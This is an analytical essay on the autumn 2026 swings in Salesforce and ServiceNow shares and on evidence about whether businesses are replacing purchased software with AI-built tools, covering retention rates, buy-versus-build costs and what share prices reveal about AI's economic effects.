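On 6 October 2026 the S&P 500's software and services index reached its highest level since November 2025, after its best quarter since the spring of 2020. Analysts said the fear of AI had been overblown. By 20 November, ServiceNow had lost 42% of its value in just over three weeks. By early December, Salesforce was down 30% for the year, a slightly larger loss than in late February.

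### What drove the recovery

The index had fallen more than 26% from late January to its low in April, so it had to rise by at least 35% to pass its January level. Over the same months, analysts raised their forecast of the sector's 2026 profit growth from 13.8% to 20.6%, according to LSEG data reported by Sunil. If both forecasts use the same 2025 profits as their base, expected 2026 profits rose by about 6% (1.206/1.138 = 1.06).

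The twelve-month profit forecast rose by about another 8% over the half-year as it rolled forward. The rest of the gain came from investors paying more for each dollar of forecast profit.

| Source of the 35% gain | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Higher forecasts for 2026 | 6% |
| Later months entering the forecast | 8% |
| Higher forward price-earnings ratio | 18% |

The three contributions multiply to 35%. By this rough calculation, the forward price-earnings ratio rose from about 20 in April to between 23 and 24 in October, still far below the 32.6 of October 2025. The higher forecasts support the view that the winter sell-off was an overreaction. But more than half of the recovery, and all of the fall before it, came from a change in what investors would pay for expected profits. Investors may have become less worried about software's distant future, or they may have accepted a lower return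 for taking the risk.

The higher forecasts are also hard to explain without Microsoft, which dominates the group. Microsoft earned over $100 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, so a 6% increase in the whole group's profits is worth more than $6 billion. ServiceNow earns about $4 billion a year on its own adjusted measure, and CrowdStrike only a little over $1 billion. A 10% increase in the forecasts for both would have added about $500 million, and the same increase for Salesforce would have added little more than $1 billion.

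Microsoft rents computing power to AI developers and owns part of OpenAI, so AI's success can raise its profits. An increase in the sector's forecast profits is therefore weak evidence of whether AI threatens companies that sell subscriptions to office workers.

### Companies that had not recovered

Sunil credits the rally partly to strong results from Salesforce, ServiceNow and the consultancy Accenture, and to partnerships with AI developers. Both software companies beat profit forecasts in the summer. By December, Salesforce had beaten expectations for seven straight quarters, according to Jadeja (2026) in *Salesforce Beat Earnings but Is Down 10% and Nearly 28% This Year*. ServiceNow's streak lasted six quarters, until October.

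Yearly recurring revenue from Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, grew from $100 million to $1.5 billion within 18 months of its launch, Henriques and two co-authors reported in August. The $1.5 billion is about 3% of the revenue Salesforce expects this year. They argued that AI models were becoming interchangeable but Salesforce's store of customer data was not, because an agent working on a sale still needs to look up the customer, record the conversation and keep the contract.

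Investors were only partly convinced. On 28 September, Salesforce was still down 14% for the year and ServiceNow 16%, although the index was about to reach a new high. Shares in other kinds of software company had done best. Snowflake, which stores and analyses companies' data, had gained 49%, and three large security companies were on their way to doubling.

IBM's shares, by contrast, fell 25% on 14 July, their steepest one-day fall since 1987, according to 每日经济新闻's *SERVICENOW股价大跌22%，创2016年以来最大盘中跌幅* (2026). The fall was nearly twice the one that followed Anthropic's COBOL post in February, and IBM cut its revenue forecast that same month. The index still had its best quarter in six years.

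### Two falls in September

The table lists the main shocks of the autumn. The figures for 28 September and 16 October, and those for Salesforce and the IGV software fund on 29 October, are from morning trading.

| Date | News | Salesforce | ServiceNow | IGV fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | −4% | −5% | |
| 28 September | Meta's business platform | −4.2% | −5.0% | |
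| 16 October | Worries about AI financing | −4% | −5% | −4% |
| 29 October | ServiceNow's forecast | −6% | −27% | −5% |
| 17 November | Technical failures, Anthropic's share listing | −9.5% | −6.5% | −3.3% |
| 3 December | Salesforce's forecast | −10% | | |

On 8 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revived the fear that a general-purpose agent could compete with specialised software (Insider Monkey, *GPT-6 Astra Wiped 4%-5% Off Salesforce and ServiceNow in a Day*). The same fear had moved prices in February. It faded faster this time, since the software index was at its high for the year four weeks later.

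At 8:36 a.m. New York time on 28 September, Meta announced a platform for selling AI to businesses and said it had hired CJ Desai, the chief executive of the database company MongoDB, to run it. Salesforce, ServiceNow and Snowflake each lost 4% to 5% within minutes. Meta gave no prices, named no customers and set no revenue target. *Why Salesforce, ServiceNow and Snowflake All Dropped 4% Within Minutes* (South, 2026) compared each company's loss with its exposure. Salesforce faced the most direct competition, because Meta's agents on WhatsApp already handle sales and customer service. Nothing in the announcement concerned ServiceNow, and Snowflake had the weakest link to it.

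Yet ServiceNow fell further than Salesforce, and Snowflake almost as far. A fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 was down only 0.75%, so the general market accounts for little of this. Investors seem to have sold software shares as a group before considering the details. Snowflake's shares had recovered to a 3% loss by 9:58 a.m.

MongoDB fell 21% after losing its chief executive, although South expected the company to reaffirm its forecasts the next day. Meta also fell, by 4%, losing about $66 billion in value. If investors had simply expected Meta to win customers from Salesforce, Meta's shares should have risen. Investors may have expected a price war that would leave every supplier worse off, or disliked Meta spending on another new business when they already thought it was spending too much on AI. Mark Zuckerberg had called selling to businesses "a somewhat different muscle" for Meta.

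By mid-October both Salesforce and ServiceNow cost more than they had before Meta's announcement, by about 6% and 10%.

### Falling when AI looks weak

On 16 October software shares fell, apparently for the opposite reason. Investors had begun to doubt whether anyone could finance the planned spending on AI data centres. The IGV fund lost 4%, against 1.35% for the Nasdaq 100 fund, according to Moadel (2026), in *Enterprise Software Stocks Fall as AI Financing Worries Spread*.

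Fear of replacement cannot explain this. If AI developers run short of money, they have less to spend on competing with Salesforce. In the earlier example with two possible futures, raising the chance that AI disappoints from 60% to 70% would lift software shares from 72 to 79.

Moadel's explanation is that Palantir, ServiceNow and Salesforce all sell software that benefits from AI spending. This is plausible for Palantir, a data-analysis company whose growth depends on AI projects, and for a fund that also holds cloud companies such as Oracle. It is less plausible for Salesforce, whose AI agents bring in a few per cent of its revenue. Another possibility is that investors wanted a higher return from all risky shares once they became nervous about financing. That would hurt software shares more than most, but a fall three times as large as that of other large technology companies would be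 surprising.

The same thing seems to have happened on a smaller scale on 4 December. AktienCheck's *Kein Ende der Software-Sorgen* (2026) attributes part of the pressure on Salesforce's shares to a report of weak revenue at OpenAI. Three months earlier, Salesforce had fallen because an OpenAI model looked too strong. Weak sales at OpenAI may mean that businesses are buying less technology of every kind, which would be bad for Salesforce even if a competitor is also struggling.

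ServiceNow's shares were back above their previous level by 28 October, less than two weeks after the financing scare. They closed that day at $150, 2% below their price at the start of the year.

### ServiceNow's forecast

ServiceNow published its third-quarter results that evening, and the next day its shares fell 26.95% to $109.67, according to AiSeek's *ServiceNow shares fell 26.95% after Q3 report; Pomerantz opened investor investigation* (2026). Some reports give a loss of 19%, 22% or 24% because the shares kept falling during the day. Unlike in the three earlier shocks, the news came from the company and concerned its own sales.

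ServiceNow's revenue rose 20.5% to $4.11 billion, slightly above expectations. Adjusted profit was $1.00 per share, below the $1.02 analysts had expected. Net income under standard accounting fell by about 45% to $277 million (金融界's *ServiceNow(NOW.US)Q3净利润同比下滑近45%至2.77亿美元 股价盘后跌超18%* (2026)), and the operating margin shrank from 17% to 9.5% because of acquisition charges (24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow Q3 2026* (2026)). The shortfall in adjusted profit came from lower interest income and the cost of the debt used to buy Armis, a security company, according to 钛媒体's *ServiceNow绩后重挫超24%，拖累美股AI应用软件股下跌*. None of these results suggests that customers were leaving.

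The more worrying figure was contracted revenue for the next twelve months. It stood at $13.65 billion, up about 21% from a year earlier excluding currency movements, and ServiceNow expected growth to slow to 18.5% in the fourth quarter. *ServiceNow Tumbles 19% as Slower Contract Growth Overshadows Raised AI Target* (Moadel, 2026) reports that finance chief Gina Mastantuono gave two harmless-sounding reasons for the slowdown. Some customers had renewed early, which moved their contracts from the fourth quarter into the third. And in large AI deals, ServiceNow temporarily books some of the money as consulting instead of subscriptions, which takes half a percentage point off subscription growth.

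Moadel also reports that ServiceNow forecast revenue of $4.25–4.26 billion for the fourth quarter, below the $4.36 billion analysts expected. But ServiceNow usually forecasts subscription revenue, and the analysts' figure looks like total revenue. The company raised its full-year subscription revenue forecast in the same announcement, so there may have been no shortfall.

A slowdown of two and a half percentage points amounts to about $0.3 billion in contracted revenue, but ServiceNow's market value fell by about $42 billion. Suppose a company's cash flow grows by 20% a year for a decade and 3% a year afterwards, and investors require a return of 9% a year. If growth in the first decade is 18% instead, the company is worth 12% less. For its value to fall by 27%, growth would have to drop to about 15%. So even a permanent slowdown would justify less than half of the fall. Investors must have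 expected a steeper decline to follow, or decided they had been paying too much. At $150, the shares cost about 37 times the latest quarter's annualized adjusted profit.

ServiceNow's shares now fell on the company's own forecast, even though it raised its 2026 target for AI contracts from $1.5 billion to $1.7 billion. In February they had fallen on news about AI, when the company's forecasts were fine.

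Other software shares fell too, as if investors assumed that ServiceNow's customers were typical of the industry's. Salesforce was down 6% in the morning and Workday 5%. But 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow (NOW) Leads the Session's Decliners With a 26.53% Drop* (2026) also lists the security company Fortinet, down 20.8%, and Alphabet, down 12.7%, among the day's large losers. Those losses are too large to be a reaction to ServiceNow, so there was other bad news in technology that day besides its forecast.

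### The November slump

On 17 November Salesforce fell 9.45% to $194.52, which took its loss for the week to about 16%. It had published no new figures. ServiceNow lost 6.5% that day and kept falling, to $87.61 on 20 November.

Observers offered several explanations for the falls, and AktienCheck's *Salesforce Aktie* (2026) collects most of them. One was that a series of failures at well-known technology companies had made investors worry that software companies were especially vulnerable to people misusing AI. Another was that fund managers were selling software shares to raise money for Anthropic's stock market listing. Baystreet.ca's *What Software Stocks Like CRM, INTU, and NOW Plunged* also mentions the listing, but describes investors as panicking over Anthropic as a competitor, since its tools help people write their own software or copy someone else's.

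If fund managers sold Salesforce to buy Anthropic shares at the listing, they need not have changed their minds about Salesforce's profits, and its price should soon recover. If investors sold because they were afraid of Anthropic's products, the timing was odd, because the listing gave Anthropic more money to compete with but did not make Claude any better at replacing software.

Salesforce's shares had climbed back to about $203 by 2 December, which fits selling by funds that needed cash, but they had regained only a small part of their loss since October, so the rebound does not settle why they fell. In early November the rating agency S&P had also lowered Salesforce's credit rating from A+ to A because of its acquisitions and payments to shareholders. The downgrade may be one reason the shares fell almost three times as much as the IGV fund on 17 November.

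The Information's *ServiceNow Builds an AI Weapon to Target Salesforce Customers* suggested that Anthropic's expansion beyond coding into legal, finance, personnel and sales tools may have brought the slump back. The newsletter's main story illustrates another threat, from established software companies, which can move into each other's markets more easily if AI makes software cheaper to write.

Analysts' price targets, their estimates of a share's price in about a year, hardly reflected any of this. In mid-November the average target for Salesforce was $287, almost 50% above the price on 17 November. The 56 targets ranged from $165 to $475, so analysts who follow the company full-time and saw the same accounts disagreed about its value by a factor of almost three.

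### Salesforce's latest quarter

Salesforce published its results for the three months to October on 2 December. Adjusted profit was $4.14 per share, a fifth more than the $3.44 analysts had expected, and revenue rose 13% to $11.63 billion. But the shares fell about 10% because the company's forecasts for the following quarter were too low, according to *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026).

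| | Salesforce's forecast | Analysts' forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, current quarter | $12.14–12.29bn | $12.34bn |
| Adjusted profit per share, current quarter | $3.39–3.41 | $3.55 |
| Growth in contracted revenue | 9% | 11% |

Most of the drop in Salesforce's revenue growth, from 13% to 8–10% in the current quarter, comes from an acquisition. Salesforce bought the data-management company Informatica in November 2025. Informatica contributed $470 million to the latest quarter and nothing to the same quarter a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Without it, revenue grew by between 8% and 9%. From now on, both years' figures include Informatica, so the growth rate drops even if business continues as before.

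Salesforce's net income per share rose 13% even though its net income fell 2.5%. These figures imply that it had about 14% fewer shares than a year earlier, so the per-share increase came from buybacks rather than higher earnings. Free cash flow fell by a third to $1.5 billion, below the $1.94 billion analysts expected. Salesforce expects adjusted profit per share to drop by 18% in the current quarter even though revenue should rise, which suggests that some of the latest quarter's profit will not recur.

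Salesforce's results showed no clear sign of damage from AI. Chief executive Marc Benioff called the seats that customers buy for their employees "durable". Salesforce's AI agents and features carried out 7.2 billion tasks in the quarter, up from 4 billion in an earlier period on a restated basis (EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026)). On the day of the results, the company introduced ChatGPTforce, which lets people use Salesforce's data and tools within ChatGPT.

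AI may also be costing Salesforce money through acquisitions. It has bought or agreed to buy three companies for about $12 billion, almost 8% of its market value. Two of them, Fin and Cresta, automate customer service. An established company can keep its customers by buying the start-ups that master a new technology, but its shareholders bear the cost, much of which adjusted profit leaves out. According to Henriques and two co-authors, pessimists had by August stopped predicting that AI would make software companies obsolete and were predicting higher costs of winning customers and weaker pricing power. Salesforce's operating margin does not support the newer predictions so far, since it rose from 21.3% to 22.8%.

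*Salesforce erleidet Kurssturz nach enttäuschendem Ausblick* (2026) reports that analysts cut their price targets one after another in response to the forecast. Before trading began on 4 December, the shares cost $181.52. That evening, *Salesforce's Revenue Grew 13%, but Its Stock Is Down 30% This Year* (Lange, 2026) described a trader who was buying because Salesforce's AI business had barely started.

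At $181.52 the shares cost about 13 times annual adjusted profit, based on the forecast for the current quarter. If Salesforce paid out all of that profit and investors required a return of 9% a year, the price would imply that profits grow by only 1.5% a year for ever. Standard accounting deducts the cost of paying staff in shares, and on that measure the price is about 18 times profit at the latest quarter's rate, with implied growth of 3.6%. Both growth rates are far below Salesforce's current growth, though they would be reasonable if AI eventually reduces the number of seats.

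### Which falls lasted

Salesforce fell about 4% and ServiceNow about 5% on each of 8 September, 28 September and 16 October, although the news was different each time: first a better AI model, then a new competitor with no product details, then a possible shortage of money for AI. If investors had been working out what each piece of news meant for each company's cash flows, the falls would probably have differed more. The shares also recovered at least most of their losses within weeks, as we would expect if changes of mood had caused the falls.

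Shares that fell on the companies' own forecasts have not recovered. ServiceNow lost 27% on 29 October and another 20% by 20 November. It is too early to judge Salesforce's fall in December. This pattern suggests that investors learn more about cash flows from a software company's forecast than from an AI developer's announcement, but it rests on only a few cases. The September falls came during a strong rally, which would have lifted the shares again whatever had caused them to fall, and ServiceNow's forecast came just before an industry-wide slump.

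| | Salesforce | ServiceNow |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | about $262 | about $153 |
| 28 September, after Meta's announcement | $224 | $129 |
| 28 October | about $243 | $150 |
| 17 November | $195 | $93 |
| Latest price | $182 (4 December) | $88 (20 November) |

The autumn falls also make it harder to call the winter sell-off a mistake. On 24 February, ServiceNow's shares were down 30% for the year. In October they were about 40% above that day's price, but by late November they were almost a fifth below it. Judging the sell-off by whether the price recovered would therefore have given opposite answers a month apart, while ServiceNow's revenue kept growing by about 20% a year.

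This instability is easier to understand if most of these companies' value depends on years that nobody can forecast. The summer's results showed whether AI would cut software sales in 2026 but could not show what will happen in 2035, so a small disappointment was enough to revive investors' doubts about the long term. Rebecca Wettemann, who runs the research firm Valoir, said in October that the collapse had not happened "anywhere near as fast" as some people on Wall Street expected, which leaves open whether it will happen later. Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Management, expects the real test in the second half of 2027, when new data centres could supply enough computing power to make AI coding a bigger threat to software companies.

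## Are customers replacing the software they buy?

Nearly a third of respondents to a global business survey in spring 2026 said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build the same function with AI. But packaged software has taken a growing share of American software investment since 2022, and existing customers of most large listed software companies still pay more each year than the year before. If customers are replacing the software they buy, they have only just begun, or they are doing it in places these figures don't cover.

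### What customers can now build

*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) looks for signs that organisations are writing software instead of buying it. It defines the "software substitution frontier" as the functions that customers could build and maintain, to a standard they accept, for less than it costs to buy them. The paper compares tasks rather than whole products, because a company that uses an expensive image editor only to crop pictures and remove backgrounds can replace it with a tool that does just those two things.

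AI's ability to build software has grown quickly. Since 2023, the programming tasks that leading AI agents complete with a 50% success rate have doubled in length about every 129 days, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The lowest cost of solving at least 60% of the exercises in one coding test fell from $186.50 in December 2024 to $4.80 eight months later.

Programmers have also published more free imitations of commercial products. Malo and colleagues chose 12 products in advance, including Photoshop, Notion and Grammarly, and found up to 575 open-source alternatives. A third of these were created after February 2025, when Anthropic previewed its coding agent. The most ambitious project they describe is the Craft suite, 12 programs meant to replace products such as Photoshop, Excel and AutoCAD. In 12 days of public development, its developers and hundreds of outside contributors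 produced 2.6 million lines of code, much of it with AI. By the project's own estimate, the typical program was about half ready for real work.

Spending has not followed so far. The table splits American private investment in software into three types. The middle row is the total minus the other two.

| Type of software | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Packaged software | 46.3% | 49.6% |
| Software that outside firms write to order | 39.7% | 37.1% |
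| Software that organisations write for themselves | 14.0% | 13.3% |

The last row is a poor test, because government statisticians value in-house software by what employers pay their developers. If the same staff write twice as much software with AI, the figure does not change. The packaged share is a better test, because it should have fallen if customers were cancelling on a large scale. But the data end in 2025, before the events that frightened investors.

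Homebrew, which some Mac users use to install programs, has more recent figures. Yearly installations of Notion, a program for notes and shared documents, rose from about 6,000 in 2019 to 61,000 in 2026, and AppFlowy, a free alternative, had only 2.4% as many. Bruno is a free alternative to Postman, which programmers use to test connections between programs. It reached 54% of Postman's installations, though Postman's installations more than doubled over the same seven years. These figures don't show how many customers pay for the software. Bruno is also older than ChatGPT, so its success may have little to do with AI.

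### How much is one forgone purchase worth?

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), by the consultancy McKinsey, reports a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, from chief executives to junior staff. McKinsey asked about purchases only if the respondent's organisation regularly used AI, as nearly nine in ten did. Of these respondents, 32% said their organisation had decided against buying at least one product or feature because it could build the function itself with coding agents. The share ranged from 17% in the public sector to 41% in technology, where companies already employ many programmers.

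A skipped purchase may be very small. Suppose a company that spends $10 million a year on software skips one tool that would have cost $30,000. The company counts fully towards the 32%, but its software spending is only 0.3% lower than it would have been. If 32% of companies did the same and the rest changed nothing, software sales would be about 0.1% lower. However, a company that skipped fifty purchases also counts only once, so the survey doesn't put an upper limit on the loss. Skipping a purchase also slows the supplier's growth rather than reducing its existing revenue, as a cancellation would.

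Other surveys suggest that most of what organisations build adds to what they buy. EY's *C-Suites Pivot from AI Adoption to Unlocking Value* (2026) reports a survey of 534 senior leaders in the United States. Of those whose organisations invest in AI, 87% said they were piloting or already using software built in-house with AI. But in a 2026 survey by the programmers' website Stack Overflow, which Malo and colleagues cite, only 18.6% of 13,338 people who build software for their own organisation said they were replacing a paid supplier. Far more were writing small scripts (77%) or internal tools for their team (63%). The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the 87% and 18.6% can't be compared directly, but they do suggest that an organisation can build a lot of software without cancelling much of what it buys.

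In the EY survey, 72% of the same leaders said problems were slowing their in-house projects. The most common were tools that staff build without the IT department's knowledge, regulatory compliance, and security. EY sells advice on such problems, so it has an interest in drawing attention to them.

### Why more code has not meant more software

Writing code is only one step in producing software that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how much the other steps hold developers back. The study followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, through three generations of AI tools. The first, autocomplete, suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents take a task and work on it alone. The study compared each adopter with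 a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI in the year of adoption were probably using it privately.

Developers record their work in commits, which are saved sets of related changes. Autocomplete increased commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. The gains shrank at each later stage:

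| Output with all three kinds of tool | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain this by bottlenecks. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and approve the release. If programmers write code three times as fast but review it at the old speed, unreviewed code piles up. A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, is:

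output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

C is the amount of code and H is the human effort spent reviewing and releasing it. Both start at 1. The exponents correspond to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, the study's estimate of how easily AI code can replace human effort. An elasticity of zero would mean it cannot replace any. If C rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise output by no more than 26%.

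The study also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. Developers launched more new apps from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

Neither result covers software that organisations write for their own use. An internal tool avoids the last bottleneck because it already has users and doesn't have to be discovered in a shop. It still needs review, and the organisation has to maintain it for as long as anyone uses it. The bottlenecks may also ease as AI gets better at testing and reviewing code.

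### When buying wins and when it loses

Malo and colleagues list the costs a customer should compare when choosing whether to buy or build software. A buyer pays for the subscription, for connecting the product to other systems and for administering it, and bears the cost of being tied to one supplier. A builder pays to write, test, host and maintain the program, and to move the data. The customer must also include the expected cost of failure, which is the chance of a failure times the damage it would do. Building makes sense if it costs less in total, after allowing for things that are hard to price, such as convenience and control.

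A common rule of thumb is that 60–80% of a program's lifetime cost comes after the first version is finished. Klotz (2026) argues in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* that AI reduces the cost of the first version much more than the later costs. People still have to check security, adapt the program to new requirements and prove to regulators that it works. A supplier can spread these costs over all its customers. An organisation that builds its own software also bears the losses if the software fails, and possibly the legal liability, because AI developers disclaim responsibility for the code their tools write.

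Two hypothetical products, each with 200 users, show how much this matters. The first is a customer records system that costs $50 per user per month, and the second is a simple project board that costs $15. The records system holds sensitive data, and the company estimates a 5% chance of a failure that would cost it $3 million.

| Cost over five years ($ thousand) | Customer records | Project board |
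|---|---|---|
| **Buying** | | |
| Subscription | 600 | 180 |
| Connection and administration | 100 | 10 |
| Total | 700 | 190 |
| **Building** | | |
| Writing the code | 400 | 120 |
| Testing and moving data | 150 | 20 |
| Hosting | 100 | 10 |
| Maintenance and security | 600 | 60 |
| Expected cost of failure | 150 | 10 |
| Total without AI | 1,400 | 220 |
| Total if AI cuts the cost of writing code by 80% | 1,080 | 124 |

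Without AI, the company should buy both products. With AI, it should still buy the records system, because writing the code was less than a third of the cost of building it. AI would also have to cut maintenance and security costs by almost two thirds before building became cheaper. But building the project board with AI costs about a third less than buying it, because the board needs little upkeep and does little damage if it fails.

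Klotz reaches a similar conclusion for real products. Building software has become most attractive for simple utilities and for custom applications that set a company apart from its competitors, while regulated and critical systems mostly remain cheaper or safer to buy. Suppliers can also use AI to improve their own products.

This gives the customer the bargaining power that Oliver Hart described. The supplier of the project board would have to cut its price by 37% to match the cost of building. Malo and colleagues expect this kind of pressure on prices to come before lost sales, and a count of cancelled subscriptions would not include it.

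### Customers who stay but pay less

Net revenue retention captures both cancellations and price pressure. It is the revenue a company gets this year from the customers it had a year ago, divided by what those same customers paid then. Suppose they paid $100 million last year. Since then, customers who paid $6 million of that have left, others have cut seats worth $4 million, and the rest have added $15 million by buying more and paying higher prices. Net revenue retention is 105%. Gross retention, which ignores the additions, is 90%.

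Net retention has been falling for years. Tunguz (2026), a technology investor, found that it dropped from 125% in 2022 to 112% in 2025 at 25 listed software companies. OnlyCFO's *2026 State of GTM* put it at 109% for listed companies in 2026, and still declining. At 109%, existing customers as a group still spend 9% more than a year earlier, so most suppliers are not shrinking.

AI is probably not the main cause of the decline up to 2025. Tunguz saw no sudden drop when ChatGPT came out or when businesses adopted AI assistants. Bain's *Why SaaS Stocks Have Dropped* (2026) points out that many customers already have the core functions they need, which leaves less to sell them. But Bain also thinks AI has slowed growth, because buyers are putting more of their attention and money into AI tools.

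Net retention at the weakest companies fell quickly in 2026. In Tunguz's sample of 25 companies, the cutoff for the bottom quarter dropped from 106% to 101% in three months, though two or three companies can move the cutoff a lot in a sample that small. Net retention was 98% at Zoom and 96% at Asana, which both sell products that are fairly easy to replace. Not every weak company has the same problem. Tunguz attributes the 94% at the payments company Bill.com to hard times among its small-business customers. Other companies have been stable. Freshworks, which sells customer-support software, reported 104% in both the second and third quarters, according to Makhana Mornings' *Freshworks’ billion-dollar milestone puts larger customers in focus* (2026).

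Surveys that include smaller companies show lower retention. Aleph's *Net revenue retention (NRR) benchmarks for SaaS in 2026* (2026) puts median net revenue retention at 102% for 2025. Aleph also reports that gross retention fell from 88% to 84% in a survey of 342 software companies. But Bain found average gross retention of around 90% or better in early 2026, so there is no sign that customers are leaving en masse.

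Most of a software company's value comes from distant years, so even a drop of four percentage points in annual revenue retention matters. A company that keeps 88% of its existing revenue each year has 28% of it left after ten years, before any additional sales, compared with 17% for a company that keeps 84%.

### Fewer seats and higher prices

Software companies that charge per seat had a median net retention of 98% in 2025, according to Aleph, compared with 108% for those that charge by use. Customers needing fewer seats could explain the gap, but so could differences in what the companies sell. Companies that charge by use often sell computing power or AI services, for which demand is growing anyway.

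Bain says some suppliers have reported slower seat growth as their customers become more efficient. In its example, a customer buys 450 seats instead of 500 and has an agent do the remaining work. An 11% price increase would offset the lost revenue. OnlyCFO warns that price increases and long contracts can sustain net retention for a while after a product starts losing its appeal.

Few employers have reduced their staff because of AI so far. In the McKinsey survey, 14% of respondents at organisations that use AI said it had contributed to a smaller workforce over the past year, and two thirds reported little or no change. If the organisations reporting cuts are of average size and each cut a tenth of its staff, the total number of employees falls by only 1.4%. The number of software seats can fall faster if some employees keep their jobs but stop needing a program. More respondents, 39%,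 expect AI to shrink their workforce in the coming year, but the share who expected cuts a year earlier was more than twice the share who later reported them.

Salesforce shows how large the effect could be in one department. According to Tunguz, its chief executive said in September 2025 that the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 and that its own AI agents were handling half of its customer interactions. A customer that made the same cut would need about 44% fewer seats for support staff. But Salesforce sells these agents, so it has a reason to present its own use of them as a success.

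### Charging by use

If customers need fewer seats, suppliers can instead charge for the work their software does, such as each customer query that an agent resolves. In the EY survey, 82% of leaders whose organisations invest in AI expected per-seat pricing to become less relevant in their industry over the next five years.

Such a change can maintain a supplier's revenue but not its profit, because the supplier has to pay for the computing power that each agent task uses. OnlyCFO contrasts an AI product that has a 30% gross margin with one that has 75%. Suppose a customer pays $600,000 a year for 500 seats and then drops to 450. The supplier loses $60,000 of revenue and, at a 75% margin, $45,000 of gross profit. To earn that back at a 30% margin, it must sell the customer $150,000 of agent work. The customer now pays $690,000, so net retention is a strong 115%, but the supplier's gross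 profit is the same as before.

Customers may also resist bills that rise with use. In the EY survey, nearly all leaders whose organisations pay for AI by the token said the cost had made them reconsider their approach. But 37% of them were expanding their use of AI, while 15% were cutting it back.

### Which of the three threats is visible?

Of the three threats investors feared in early 2026, the loss of seats has the most support in the data. Seat-based companies keep less of their revenue, and some suppliers report slower seat growth. The effect still looks modest, and AI is only one of several likely causes.

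Plenty of evidence shows that customers build software with AI, but little shows that they cancel subscriptions as a result. The 32% figure suggests that suppliers are losing some new sales to AI, though nobody has measured how many. Suppliers of simple products should lose business first, and Asana's low retention fits that.

The hardest threat to judge is that AI developers would sell agents directly to a software company's customers. The developers' sales are growing extremely fast. In April, the investment firm Meritech (2026) noted that Anthropic was adding billions of dollars in annualised revenue in a single month, while most listed software companies were struggling to grow by more than 15% a year. Some of that money may come from budgets that would otherwise have paid for more software, as Bain suggests, and some may replace wages or payments to freelancers. Fiverr, a marketplace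 for freelance work, lost 22% of its active buyers in the year to mid-2026, and its management partly blamed AI.

Direct competition is clearest in programming tools. Microsoft's GitHub Copilot was the first widely used AI coding assistant, but Tunguz reports that its daily installations peaked and began to fall within six months after Anthropic and OpenAI launched competing agents. However, Copilot was itself a young AI product, and a programmer can switch coding assistants far more easily than a bank can replace its accounting system.

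### How long contracts delay the evidence

Stack Overflow shows how fast people can leave a service when they don't have to wait for a contract to expire. The site is free to use, and people posted about 113,000 questions a month there in 2022 but fewer than 1,000 in September 2026. The decline began years before ChatGPT but became much steeper afterwards.

Business customers often have to wait for their contracts to expire before they can leave. Suppose a software company has three-year contracts that expire evenly over time, and that in early February 2026 customers who provide 15% of its revenue decided to leave as soon as they could. By early December, only 28% of the contracts would have come up for renewal, so the company would have lost about 4% of its revenue, which a moderate price increase could hide. With one-year contracts, it would already have lost 12.5%. The retention figures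 for 2026 are therefore evidence against a mass departure of customers on short contracts, but much weaker evidence about customers on long ones.

OnlyCFO reports that contracts are getting shorter, partly because buyers don't want to be tied to a product that may be obsolete in a year. Shorter contracts should make any losses visible sooner, and they leave suppliers with less guaranteed revenue. But a customer that signed a three-year contract in January 2026, just before Anthropic released its legal plugin, does not have to decide whether to renew until January 2029. Malo and colleagues suggest checking by 2028 whether the share of in-house builders who are replacing paid suppliers has risen above 18.6%. They allow until 2031 for the pressure to show up in suppliers' seats, prices and revenue.

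## What share prices can measure about AI's economic effects

When a customer uses the threat of AI to get a lower price, the customer gains what the software supplier loses. If such competition permanently cuts the software industry's profits by $10 billion a year, the companies' shares lose $10 billion / 0.09 = $111 billion in value at a discount rate of 9%. But the economy is not $111 billion poorer, because customers pay at least $10 billion a year less for the same software.

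When software suppliers cut prices, customers usually gain more than shareholders lose. Suppose suppliers have 100 million seats and cut the yearly price from $500 to $400. Existing customers save $10 billion a year. If the lower price attracts 10 million new users who value a seat at between $400 and $500, they gain about $50 each, or $0.5 billion in total. The suppliers lose less than $10 billion because the new seats bring in some revenue.

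The same fall in share prices can accompany very different effects on the economy. In the table, customers initially pay $15 billion a year for software that costs $5 billion to supply. The figures are yearly gains and losses in billions of dollars.

| What happens | Software companies | Customers | AI developers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers cut prices by $10bn | −10 | +10 | 0 | 0 |
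| Customers pay an AI developer $12bn for a product that also costs $5bn to supply | −10 | +3 | +7 | 0 |
| Customers build the software themselves for $3bn | −10 | +12 | 0 | +2 |
| Suppliers spend $10bn more on computing power just to keep their customers | −10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

Software shares lose $111 billion in every row, but the economy has a loss only in the last row. That row assumes that the extra computing does nothing useful for customers and earns its sellers no profit.

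Most of the gains are hard to find in share prices. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies during the sell-off of early 2026, so their gains could affect share prices only indirectly, through listed shareholders such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet. The customers' gains are spread across many companies. If those customers were listed companies worth $50 trillion and kept all their savings, a gain of $111 billion would raise their shares by 0.2%. That would be indistinguishable from an ordinary day's movements, and an event study that subtracts the market's return would remove it. If competition forces the customers to pass the savings on to households, the gains won't appear in share prices.

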